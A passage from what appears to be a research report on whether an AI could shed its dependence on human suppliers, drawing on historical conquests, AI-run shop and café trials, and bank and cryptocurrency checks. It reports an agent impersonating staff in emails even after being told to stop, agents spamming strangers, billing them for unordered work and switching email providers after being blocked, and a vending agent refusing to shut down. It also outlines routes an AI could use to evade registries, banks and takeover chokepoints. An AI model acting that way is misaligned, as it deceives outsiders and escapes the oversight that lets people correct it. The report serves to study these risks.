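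The proposal is still at an early stage. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced it in the state legislature, and Markovic wrote in December that the draft had cleared a legislative subcommittee.

Argentina's plan would put more of the risk on a person. President Javier Milei proposed "non-human corporations" in June, but the bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors in an ordinary company can generally lose only what they put in, whereas this promoter could also lose a house and savings. That would make it riskier to copy companies, because a promoter who backed 1,000 of them would be liable for all their debts. Liability would deter a promoter with no money much less. Compulsory insurance might help, since an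 insurer would have a reason to find out what the AI was doing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* points out that Milei himself has acknowledged "real risks" in letting AIs exercise independent judgement. It also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered US voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% thought advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The poll doesn't show what voters would think of an AIC, in which the company has rights but the AI managing it does not.

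In California, by contrast, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, under a law called AB 316 that has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses a Canadian case with a similar result, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a tribunal refused to treat the airline's chatbot as separate from the airline.

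AB 316 could help victims of a machine corporation with no money, because they could also sue the AI's developer. They would still have to find the developer and prove the rest of their case. Since they can sue only after they have been harmed, the law can make developers more careful but can't by itself stop an AI that is already running.

### Company registration as a chokepoint

Registration is a weak chokepoint because every American state and nearly every country offers it. Jurisdictions generally recognise companies validly formed elsewhere, though they can impose limits. If Delaware refused to register an AI's company, the AI might register in the Marshall Islands and still trade with Americans. It could also take over an existing company or pay a person to front for a new one.

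Company registers are also a poor way to see what an AI is doing. They typically list a company's name and address, and sometimes its directors, but not who makes the decisions. A registry of AI agents would help with companies that reported honestly, but it would miss an AI that pretended to be a human manager unless someone else checked.

A cutoff would usually be slow. The company could challenge its dissolution in court and move its money while the case continued, and its servers would keep running until somebody stopped paying for them or switched them off. But closing one small company would do far less harm to others than shutting down a cloud region, so governments might be more willing to do it. That could change if AI-run companies employed many people or supplied essential services.

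An AI would need legal standing for as long as its suppliers required it, which could be most of the transitional phase. But if officials relied on the AI's advice, they might register any company it asked for.

Registration would be much more useful if other suppliers relied on it. If banks, cloud companies and landlords refused to deal with any company without a verified, responsible person, an AI would gain very little from registering one in the Marshall Islands. Those suppliers would then be the chokepoint, and the rule would work only if most of the ones an AI could turn to applied it.

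## What past industrial transitions and conquests show

Nobody has yet seen an AI stop needing its suppliers, but new machines, companies and armies have often relied on an older order at first and later displaced it. Their histories give some idea of how long that reliance lasts and when the old order can no longer stop the newcomer. Industrial history is the better guide to how quickly an industry can become able to supply itself. Trading companies and conquerors are closer to an AI with plans of its own, because they had aims and machines do not.

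### Steam engines and machine tools

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but for several years nobody could make a large cylinder accurately enough to stop steam leaking past the piston. In 1774 the English ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a machine for boring cannon, and he soon built a similar one that could bore cylinders accurately enough. For about twenty years Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, bought nearly all their cylinders from him.

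Wilkinson could have stopped Boulton and Watt's business, at least for a while. But he made money from the cylinders he supplied and used Watt's engines in his own ironworks. He lost his position as their supplier after they discovered, in the mid-1790s, that he had been building engines without paying to use their patent. They opened their own foundry in 1796. Twenty years earlier they would probably have had to put up with him, because nobody else could make the cylinders.

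The machine-tool industry came closer to supplying itself. A lathe shapes metal parts, including the parts of other lathes, so toolmakers could use their own products to make more. The economist Nathan Rosenberg studied the industry's development in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*. Bresnahan (2019) applies two of Rosenberg's ideas to computing in *Technological change in ICT*. One is technological convergence, in which makers of very different products, such as guns, sewing machines and bicycles, needed much the same drilling, milling and grinding. The other is collective learning, in which a toolmaker that solved a problem for one customer could sell the solution to others.

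Convergence supports Cotra's view that companies could automate even obscure suppliers. If thousands of small firms rely on the same few operations, robots that learned those operations could work in most of those firms. But the history also shows that an industry can make its own machines and still depend on human workers. Machinists ran the tools throughout, and production would have stopped without them.

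### Electricity in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used an electric motor to drive machinery the following year. Motors took more than three decades to overtake steam engines. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the shares of the total capacity for driving factory machines:

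| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Water power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 13% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 7% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 3% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 1% |

At first, electric motors depended on equipment designed for steam. A typical factory had one big engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. Early buyers replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine, though individual motors became common only after the First World War. They let owners place machines in the order of the work instead of in rows beneath a shaft, and Devine thinks this contributed to faster productivity growth. Manufacturing output per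 hour of labour grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards.

The motors also needed a supply of electricity. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919, electric utilities supplied 57% of that capacity, and steam turbines soon made up most of the utilities' own generating capacity. Industry therefore still relied on steam, but the steam power moved from thousands of factories to fewer power stations. A factory that scrapped its steam engine then depended on a supplier that could cut off its power.

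Factories were slow to electrify partly because their old equipment still worked. The economist Paul David, quoted in *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, blamed the slow pace on how unprofitable it was to replace that equipment. Machine tools also had to be adapted to run on individual motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had done this for only 30% of their products. Factories were also waiting for transmission lines and finance, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926.

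This supports the expectation in Lee and *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations will change slowly. The growth rates also show the risk of extending an early trend. The capacity of factory motors doubled about every three years between 1899 and 1909, every six years in the next decade and every nine in the one after that. Part of the slowdown was unavoidable, because there were fewer steam engines left to replace. Robots that built more robots and factories would not meet that limit so soon.

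Some older factories kept their overhead drive shafts until the 1960s, but their owners had no control over anyone else's electricity. Late adopters have leverage over a newcomer only if the newcomer needs what they make.

Electric motors met little resistance because the owners of steam engines were the ones buying them. In North Carolina, electrification raised average wages but reduced labour's share of income, so workers could earn more while their employers came to depend on them less.

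### Car plants that made aircraft

American aircraft production in the Second World War shows how much faster industry can change when a government pays for it. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, puts output at about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, less than half of them military, and more than 96,000 military aircraft in 1944. The later aircraft were also much larger, so output by weight grew 45-fold, doubling about every nine months for four years.

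The number of workers rose perhaps sixteenfold, and each produced nearly three times as much as before. The official historians considered new production methods the most important cause of the growth. In 1940 skilled mechanics had built each plane from the floor up, adjusting the parts as they went. Assembly lines divided the job into small tasks for unskilled people, who probably could never have learned the old trade in time. AI-directed labour might have a similar effect. The historians also considered a shortage of experienced managers one of the main limits on growth, and AIs could relieve that shortage too. But the AIs would still need to find workers, or build robots to replace them.

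Much of the extra capacity came from the car industry. According to San Jose State University, American companies sold an average of 3.3 million cars a year between 1935 and 1941, and only 139 in 1943. The conversion was quick once it began. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, in its chapter on the expansion of aircraft plants, reports that the government halted passenger car production after 31 January 1942, and that by June about 66% of the industry's machine tools were doing war work. The companies had previously said they could convert only 10% or 15%.

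Car companies went on to build well over half of the country's aircraft engines. The university puts their share at 75%, but a wartime report in Time gives 75% as the share the industry had committed to build. Ford's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, also made 6,791 B-24 bombers. Its monthly output peaked at 428 in August 1944 according to the official history, or at 453 that April according to The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*.

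Even with nearly unlimited money, a new aircraft assembly plant took an average of 31 months to reach full operation. Converting a car-engine factory took about 23 months, no less than building a new engine plant, because the specialised machinery was the slowest part. So robot makers that took over existing factories might save less time than they hoped.

The car companies relied on aircraft firms for designs, licences and technical help, and on the government for money. The government paid 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. The aircraft firms didn't want the newcomers because they feared the competition. Until 1940 the War Department respected their wishes and kept trial orders away from car companies.

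The aircraft firms also had leverage over the government. In mid-1940 Congress set aside $400 million for 4,000 planes but cut the permitted profit on aircraft from 12% to 8%. The manufacturers refused to sign, and seven weeks later the War Department had contracts for just 33 of the planes. The firms could wait because they had plenty of British orders. In October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let the firms write off new factories faster.

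Car companies resisted for a different reason. None would convert its plants alone, because its competitors would have gone on selling cars. The 1942 order solved this by making all of them stop making cars at the same time. A government could use a similar order to make reluctant suppliers help an AI's industry grow quickly or, if it wanted to stop the AI, to make them all refuse to supply it.

When the war ended, the car companies left aviation and the old aircraft firms regained their industry. Frederick Rentschler, who chaired one of those firms, had worried that the car industry might become a "Frankenstein's Monster" and try to take over aviation. But the car companies expected to make more money from cars, and they had been planning their return to peacetime production since about 1943. The aircraft firms were lucky that the car companies wanted to leave, and an AI that tried to stay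 would be harder to remove.

### The East India Company and its bankers

The East India Company, a trading firm with a small office in London, ended up ruling most of India. Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj*, an essay by the historian William Dalrymple, explains how much the Company depended on Indian bankers. The most important were the Jagat Seths of Bengal, a family who controlled the minting, collection and transfer of the province's revenue. Between 1718 and 1730 the Company borrowed an average of 400,000 rupees a year from them.

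The banking family was powerful enough to install or remove a ruler. In 1757 they decided to remove the young nawab of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daula, who had demanded a huge sum from them and struck the head of the house when he refused. They raised money to bribe the East India Company's commander, Robert Clive, to attack the nawab, and Clive defeated him at Plassey. The bankers probably thought they were replacing one ruler they could influence with another.

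Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The grant also brought the duties of a territorial empire (Bérubé 2020, *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788*). Indian officials kept collecting the revenue until 1772, when the Company took direct charge. In 1782 the Company announced that another firm, the house of Gopaldas, would replace the Jagat Seths as the government's banker. The family lost its main business 25 years after it had chosen Bengal's ruler.

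The Company's need for credit didn't shrink during this time, and its debt in India more than tripled between 1798 and 1806. But it now had a revenue surplus of 25 million rupees a year from Bengal, about twenty times what one of its main rivals, Mahadji Scindia, could raise from his own home territory. Any bank would lend on that security, so a banker who refused would have lost a good customer to a competitor. Some banks competed for the business, and two in Benares even asked the Company to promise them preference in supplying cash to the army.

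Military technology gave the Company a shorter advantage. In 1746, 700 Indian soldiers trained by the French in European methods beat more than 10,000 cavalry near Madras. Within about twenty years Indian states were catching up, and in 1780 the rulers of Mysore destroyed a Company force of 3,800. After that, according to Outlook India, money mattered more than weapons. *Rethinking the origins of British India* (Roy, 2013) also attributes much of the Company's success to taxable resources and its rivals' strategies.

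Historians disagree about how to describe these events. Dalrymple emphasises the violence of an unregulated company. Tirthankar Roy, quoted in a book review in Open, calls the usual story of violent conquest "bad history" and argues that many Indians preferred British rule because they didn't trust one another. But both treat Indians' cooperation as central. The bankers Dalrymple describes had sensible reasons to cooperate, since the Company paid its debts and generally left rich merchants' property alone.

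Salib and Goldstein hope that trade would give AIs a reason to keep the peace with people. The East India Company's history casts doubt on this, because the Company kept its contracts with its bankers and used their money to conquer the bankers' neighbours. Being useful to the Company also did little to protect ordinary people. A famine killed a large part of Bengal's population in 1769 and 1770, and the Company kept collecting taxes from the survivors.

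British rule always depended on Indians. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company had an army of 155,000 men, most of them Indian. These soldiers could still threaten the Company long after the bankers had lost their influence over it. In 1857, a century after Plassey, many of the Company's soldiers in northern India rebelled. The revolt ended the Company's rule, but the British government took over the following year and stayed until 1947.

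### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, used older conquests to argue that a small group can defeat much larger ones. In his 2020 post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he was responding to people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it first became more powerful than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean all began with far less power than the societies they attacked. Kokotajlo attributes their success to somewhat better technology and to skill in strategy and diplomacy.

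Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. He relied on local people for food, porters, information and, above all, soldiers. Kokotajlo estimates that native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades.

The Tlaxcalans could have destroyed Cortés's army in the summer of 1520. The Aztecs had just driven him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men, and the survivors retreated to Tlaxcala. According to Spanish accounts, Aztec envoys came to propose an alliance against the Spaniards, and one Tlaxcalan commander wanted to accept. The other leaders refused because they knew the Aztecs as enemies and the Spaniards offered them a chance to win. Tlaxcala still came under Spanish rule, though with special privileges.

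One of several objections from readers of Kokotajlo's post was that disease explained much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in late 1520, before the final siege, and other epidemics killed a large part of the native population of the Americas over the following decades. Kokotajlo replied that disease couldn't be essential because it hadn't helped Albuquerque. That is a fair answer for the Indian Ocean, but it doesn't show that Cortés would have won without smallpox.

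Albuquerque's victory was also more limited. According to the post on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso, he had about a thousand European soldiers at a time and more support from home than the Spaniards had, and by 1513 he had completed a plan to seize the region's strategic ports. This slightly overstates his success, because his attack on Aden failed that year. The Portuguese took Goa, Malacca and later Hormuz, but they mostly held harbours and forts. They still had to buy their pepper from Indian merchants, and other traders kept using routes the Portuguese didn't control.

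Another reader argued that conquerors have to leave troops behind to hold what they have taken, and can't easily turn the defeated population into soldiers. Kokotajlo answered that all three conquerors used local forces, and that Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring states soon after he beat the Aztecs. He seems right. Local soldiers let a small group grow quickly, though each new ally could have changed sides. An AI might recruit people in a similar way.

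The written record is also a problem. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers recast an exploitative project as a just war. They also had reason to understate Spanish numbers and exaggerate Spanish achievements. This makes their accounts weaker evidence that a clever minority can win against the odds, and the account of the debate in Tlaxcala may be slanted in the same way.

Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian and hadn't studied the cases in detail. In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read some history books and his overall opinion hadn't changed. The cases support his narrow point that a newcomer needn't be stronger than everyone else if it can get some of them to fight the others, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this works.

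### The Portuguese in Japan

Japan dealt with the Portuguese very differently. They arrived in 1543 with guns, which Japanese smiths soon learned to copy, and profited by shipping Chinese silk to Japan in exchange for silver. Missionaries followed the merchants and converted several local lords. In 1580 one of those lords gave the Jesuits, a Catholic order, control of the port of Nagasaki.

At that point Japan was divided, and lords on the southern island of Kyushu competed for Portuguese ships. A lord who turned them away would have enriched a rival. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was uniting the country, ordered the missionaries to leave in 1587 and took Nagasaki back, but he wanted the trade to continue and barely enforced the order.

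The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, had a firmer hold on the country and another source of foreign goods. They banned Christianity in 1614. After a rebellion of mostly Christian peasants in 1637 and 1638, they decided to expel the Portuguese, but officials first asked the Dutch whether they could supply the same goods. They expelled the Portuguese in 1639. When Macau, the Portuguese base in China, sent an embassy the next year to ask to resume trade, the Japanese executed 61 of its members. They soon confined the Dutch to a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, where guards could watch everyone who came and went.

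By the end of their 96 years in Japan, the Portuguese needed the country more than it needed them. They were easy to recognise because they arrived in large ships at a few ports. Their converts were harder to find. Some families practised Christianity in secret for more than two centuries, and in 1865 a group of them revealed themselves to a French priest in Nagasaki. A government may find it much easier to close a port to a newcomer than to find everyone who quietly supports it.

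### What these cases can't show

Most of these newcomers are famous because they won, so their cases can show how a small group might gain control, but not how likely that is. In 1528 the Spaniard Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men and much the same technology as Cortés. Only four of those who marched inland survived to reach Mexico City, eight years later. A fair estimate of the odds would have to include failed expeditions like his, trading companies that went bankrupt, and machines that nobody bought.

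The newcomers in the political cases were also human. Soldiers cut off from home could steal food or settle with local families, but an AI would stop running without electricity. On the other hand, an AI could copy itself to new computers in minutes, while the Company needed months to send a letter to London and years to train an officer. The copies might also be less likely to quarrel than Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro, whose followers killed each other.

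A bigger difficulty is that no case combines an AI's aims with its possible independence from human labour. Electric motors and lathes replaced older equipment but had no plans for anyone to discover. The conquerors did have plans, but they needed farmers, miners and taxpayers for as long as they stayed, which gave them at least some reason to keep those people alive. These cases are therefore better evidence of how people might lose control to an AI than of what would happen once it no longer needed them.

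### When the old order lost its leverage

In the political cases, local people lost their chance to stop the newcomer long before the newcomer stopped needing them. In Bengal, they lost it over about eight years, from Plassey to the revenue grant, but the British relied on Indian workers and soldiers until 1947. In Mexico, the best opportunity lasted only from 1520 to 1521, and Spain then depended on native labour for three centuries. Wilkinson, by contrast, kept his leverage over Boulton and Watt until they could make their own cylinders.

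The turning point in Bengal came when the East India Company gained an income that no single supplier could take away. It could then pay whichever bankers and soldiers were willing to serve. An AI would reach a similar position, even without owning any robots, if it earned enough and had enough possible suppliers to survive the refusal of any one of them.

Those who might have refused also had good reasons to cooperate at the time. The Tlaxcalans faced an old enemy and had no other ally as useful as Cortés. A banker in Benares who refused would have lost business to other bankers there, and a Japanese lord would have lost trade to his neighbours.

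This pattern comes from very few cases, and other cases might weaken it. Japan also shows that people can recover leverage they failed to use. No lord could risk turning the Portuguese away while Kyushu was divided, but a later government that controlled every port and had found another supplier could do so within a year of deciding to.

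## What AI agents have obtained from customers, banks and workers

The East India Company became hard to stop once it had a steady income, and an AI acting on its own would need one too. To test whether AI agents can earn one, several companies have given them real money and businesses to run. An agent is an AI system that can pursue a goal by taking actions such as sending emails or buying goods. The agents that ran a shop, a café and seven online businesses in 2026 all lost money, although two hired staff and one obtained a police permit.

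### A shop and a café

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that studies how AI agents behave, began with vending machines. In 2025 an agent called Claudius ran one in Anthropic's office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. Later that year Claudius ran another machine at the Wall Street Journal. Reporters got it to cut every price to zero and give away a PlayStation 5, and the business ended more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

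Vending agents seem to have improved since then. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) quotes Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson as doubting that people could do much better. When Fortune's journalists tested a newer agent, it rejected a forged letter telling it to treat a request as official, but it lost track of orders when dozens arrived at once. It also refused to shut itself down and hand over to a human. An agent should probably ignore such a request from a customer, so this isn't good evidence that it would disobey its owner. The vending machines also need people to restock them, which Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) mentions the company's staff would do for a fee.

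Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, interviewed job applicants by video with its camera off, and hired two full-time workers. It also incorrectly told a reporter that the shop sold tea, and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan because of a mistake with a drop-down menu.

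By September Luna had $60,000 left, and its revenue was far below the cost of running its AI model, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). That is a loss of about $8,000 a month over five months. At that rate the remaining money would last another seven or eight months, well short of the three-year lease.

Luna's workers have a lot of freedom. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores instructions that would take him off the sales floor. Luna keeps asking him to remove an electrical floor cover that it mistakes for a coaster. Still, he calls Luna a decent manager and likes its flexibility about time off. In this small example of AI-directed labour, the worker's own judgement seems to keep the shop going.

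In August, with substantial help from Andon's staff, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. The staff told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the staff reviewed the decision and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

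The Stockholm café, run by an agent called Mona, did better at first, taking in 44,000 kronor (a little over $4,000) in its first two weeks. One customer paid Mona $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to name a pastry after itself for three months. But Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports.

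The early sales didn't last. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported in June that only 18,486 of Mona's starting 300,000 kronor remained. PBS's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* gives a smaller starting budget, a little over $21,000, and attributes much of the spending to one-off setup costs. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI model cost at least as much as the café earned.

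The café had lost 715 kronor before lunch on the day of the June visit. If it lost that much every day, its remaining money would have run out within a month. The café was still open in November, so either its losses had shrunk or Andon Labs had added money. An AI with no sponsor would have had to close unless it cut its losses.

### What people still had to do

Mona obtained a police permit for outdoor seating after the police rejected its first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen. According to Andon, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona could apply because the service didn't require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use for banking and many official services.

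Mona also sent emails to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon employee's name, because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After staff told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. Nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, which shows that an agent can start impersonating people just because it helps with an ordinary task.

For the most important steps, both agents relied on Andon Labs:

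| Need | What the agents did | What people and companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Planned and equipped them | Andon Labs signed the leases |
| Money | Decided how to spend it | Andon Labs provided it, along with Luna's card |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Andon Labs employed the workers and carried out the dismissal |
| Sales | Set prices and took orders | Workers served customers, and payment companies moved the money |
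| Computing | Used it | Andon Labs managed the systems |

Luna once claimed to have signed the lease itself, but the law required a human notary. It told Sherwood News that it used Stripe for payments, Square for the checkout and Gusto for staff administration. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says it approved orders for seafood and greeting cards on its own but had to ask its human "Board" for help when a checkout tool broke.

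Finding workers was fairly easy. Mona stated in the first line of its job advertisement that an AI was hiring, and about 30 people still applied, some with PhDs. But Andon Labs guaranteed the workers' pay and legal protection, so their applications don't show that people would work for an AI without a company's backing. Luna didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked.

### Seven agents with $300 each

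Online businesses avoid the problems of leases and deliveries. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents, each running on a different model, had 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Each got a computer, an email address, a bank account containing $300 and a Stripe account for taking payments. They attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites and no customers. Their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself.

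The agents sent 2,797 emails, many to strangers who didn't want them. An agent using Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check software projects for faults, and billed people $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. One using xAI's Grok 4.5 sent unsolicited invoices totalling $81. It had also advertised a CV-writing service to job seekers, one of whom complained publicly about getting roughly three emails a day.

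Email companies intervened first by limiting or blocking the agents' messages, but the agents looked for another company that would deliver them. Bottleneck Labs halted both runs and voided all the invoices after recipients complained. The email companies had noticed the volume of messages, but only the recipients pointed out that something was wrong with the business. A payment company might eventually have stopped the invoices, but the trial ended too soon to show how long that would have taken.

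Most of the agents did much less than this. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break. Perhaps the best commercial result came from the Qwen agent, which persuaded a software developer to recommend its service online in return for a free check.

### What an agent must earn to keep running

Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 on the AI models. The agents didn't have to pay this from their $300, but an AI acting on its own would. The average cost was:

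$2,800 ÷ (7 agents × 3 days) ≈ $133 per agent per day

At that price, $300 would have lasted two and a quarter days, so an agent that had to pay its own running costs and earned nothing would have shut down before the trial ended. A full year would cost about $49,000, more than the $40,000 that Forethought uses for an American manual worker's pay. An agent selling $49 software checks could cover that with three sales a day if it had no other expenses.

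A working agent probably costs more than this average, which includes long idle periods and two runs that ended early. If those two had lasted half the planned time, for example, the average would be $156 a day. But older models tend to get cheaper. If the price of an equally capable model halved, two sales a day would be enough.

Even a modest cost can quickly use up a small income like the café's. If nine customers a day each spent 60 kronor, the café would take in 540 kronor, or about $50. A model that cost $50 a day would use all of it, leaving nothing for coffee, wages or rent.

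### How far to trust the results

Seven failures are weak evidence that agents can't earn money. If each agent had a 35% chance of making a sale, all seven would fail about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Three days is also too short for most businesses to find customers. An AI that could run many copies might need only a few to succeed. But each attempt cost about $400 in model use, so if one in a hundred succeeded, it would have to earn about $40,000 to cover the cost of them all.

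Andon Labs benefits from the attention its trials attract. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that the company opened a waiting list in September for Pion, an agent meant to run any company, and that it has vending machines in the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no purpose in the shop beyond marketing the startup. Amusing mistakes also attract attention, so it isn't clear whether the company would gain more by overstating or understating its agents' abilities.

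The results also go out of date quickly. Luna was still using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, and Andon Labs had already moved Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mona's barista found Mona much more demanding after the change, though the job was the same.

AI systems are much better at writing software than at judging how much stock a café needs, so an AI could earn more by working remotely than by running a shop. It could also earn more by attracting admirers. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to the project behind Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media following, and its fans later sent it cryptocurrency worth far more on paper, but the chatbot's human creator controlled the money.

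Willison objects that suppliers and police officers never agreed to take part in Andon's trial, and thinks a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. Requiring approval would protect outsiders from emails headed "EMERGENCY", but researchers would then learn less about what agents do when nobody is checking. None of these agents tried to hide from its owner or open a bank account against the bank's wishes, so the trials can't show how well existing checks would stop one that did.

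### Bank checks

Before opening an account, a bank normally has to establish who the customer is and, for a company, usually who owns or controls it. These know-your-customer checks are part of the wider anti-money-laundering system, in which banks also monitor payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities. To pass the checks, an AI would have to use a person or company, real or invented, as the customer.

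In their trials, Bottleneck Labs and Andon Labs provided a human or corporate customer for the bank to identify. If an AI secretly pursued its own aims inside a company, that customer would be the company, which the bank would already have approved. Even Delaware's proposed AI-managed companies would each have a member for a bank to identify. Identity checks establish who is responsible for an account, but not whether that person or an AI decides how to use the money.

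The checks catch only a small share of illicit money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities probably seized or froze around 0.2% of it. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Both estimates are old, and nobody can measure hidden money accurately, but the real share would have to be many times higher for the checks to look effective.

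Some banks have barely tried to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion after failing to monitor around 92% of its transactions by value over six years. Banks that comply produce more warnings than officials can easily use. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, or about 12,600 a day. Spending half an hour on each would take nearly 800 people reading eight hours a day, every day. AI could help with the reading, but investigators would still have to follow up the results.

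The share of money recovered is a poor measure of the danger banks pose to an AI. A bank can close an account without recovering anything from it, and the checks may deter some people from opening one. An AI would also need to pay its suppliers every month, which gives banks many chances to notice it.

Suppose a bank has a 2% chance each month of detecting and closing an AI's account. The account then has a 78% chance of surviving a year (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78), and an AI with ten separate accounts would be very unlikely to lose them all. But if the banks shared information, so that finding one account exposed the other nine, the AI's chance of having any account left after a year would fall to about 9% (0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 0.09). American law lets banks share some information about suspected money laundering but doesn't require it.

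Once a bank decides to freeze an account, it can do so quickly and with little harm to other people. But a freeze doesn't switch off computers the AI has already paid for, and the bank may hesitate if the account belongs to a profitable company. Stricter checks would also lead banks to close the accounts of more innocent people, who can then find it hard to rent a home or receive wages.

### Cryptocurrency

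A cryptocurrency account doesn't need a bank's approval. Whoever holds a secret number called a private key can spend the money, and software can generate a key in a fraction of a second. An AI could therefore receive, hold and spend money without a person or company to represent it. This is the strongest argument that payment checks will matter less for AI than for people.

An AI with cryptocurrency would still need suppliers that accepted it. Power companies, chip makers and most workers want ordinary money. To get it, the AI would usually go through an exchange, and many countries require exchanges to identify their customers, though enforcement is uneven. In 2025 the Financial Action Task Force judged that only 40 of the 138 jurisdictions it had assessed were at least "largely compliant" with its rules for cryptocurrency businesses.

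A 2025 theft showed that stolen money can be easier to trace than to stop. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the network had a strong panopticon effect and a weak chokepoint effect. Hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Most cryptocurrencies record payments publicly, so investigators could watch much of the money move. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive reported that about 69% was still traceable, 28% could no longer be traced, and less than 4% had been frozen.

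People have more control over stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep their value equal to that of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Large issuers such as Tether can freeze coins at a particular address, and an American law passed in July 2025 requires the issuers it covers to be able to do this when lawfully ordered. An AI that wanted money with a stable value might therefore depend on a few companies again. It could choose bitcoin, which has no issuer, but a sudden fall in the price could leave it unable to pay for its computing.

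For now, cryptocurrency seems to weaken the checks banks make without making them useless. It would help an AI most with small online purchases, and least with paying for premises, machinery and staff. That could change if more suppliers accepted it directly, especially from other AI agents.

### Identifying agents and people

Banks and shops increasingly want AI agents as customers because people have started using agents to shop. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced systems that help shops recognise approved agents acting for cardholders. If an agent misbehaves, the card network can trace it to a customer a bank has already checked. *IDs for AI Systems*, by Alan Chan and colleagues (2024), goes further and suggests giving individual running copies of an AI their own IDs, which could carry information such as a record of past incidents.

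These IDs, like the registry that Hoel and Aguirre propose, would miss an AI that pretended to be a person. Suppliers would need a way to tell AIs from people, and their usual tests are becoming less reliable as AI improves at writing, speaking and solving puzzles.

*Personhood credentials*, a 2024 paper by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, proposes that a trusted body, such as a government, give each person a single digital credential. The holder could use it to prove to a website that they were human without revealing their name, and different websites couldn't use it to tell that they were dealing with the same person.

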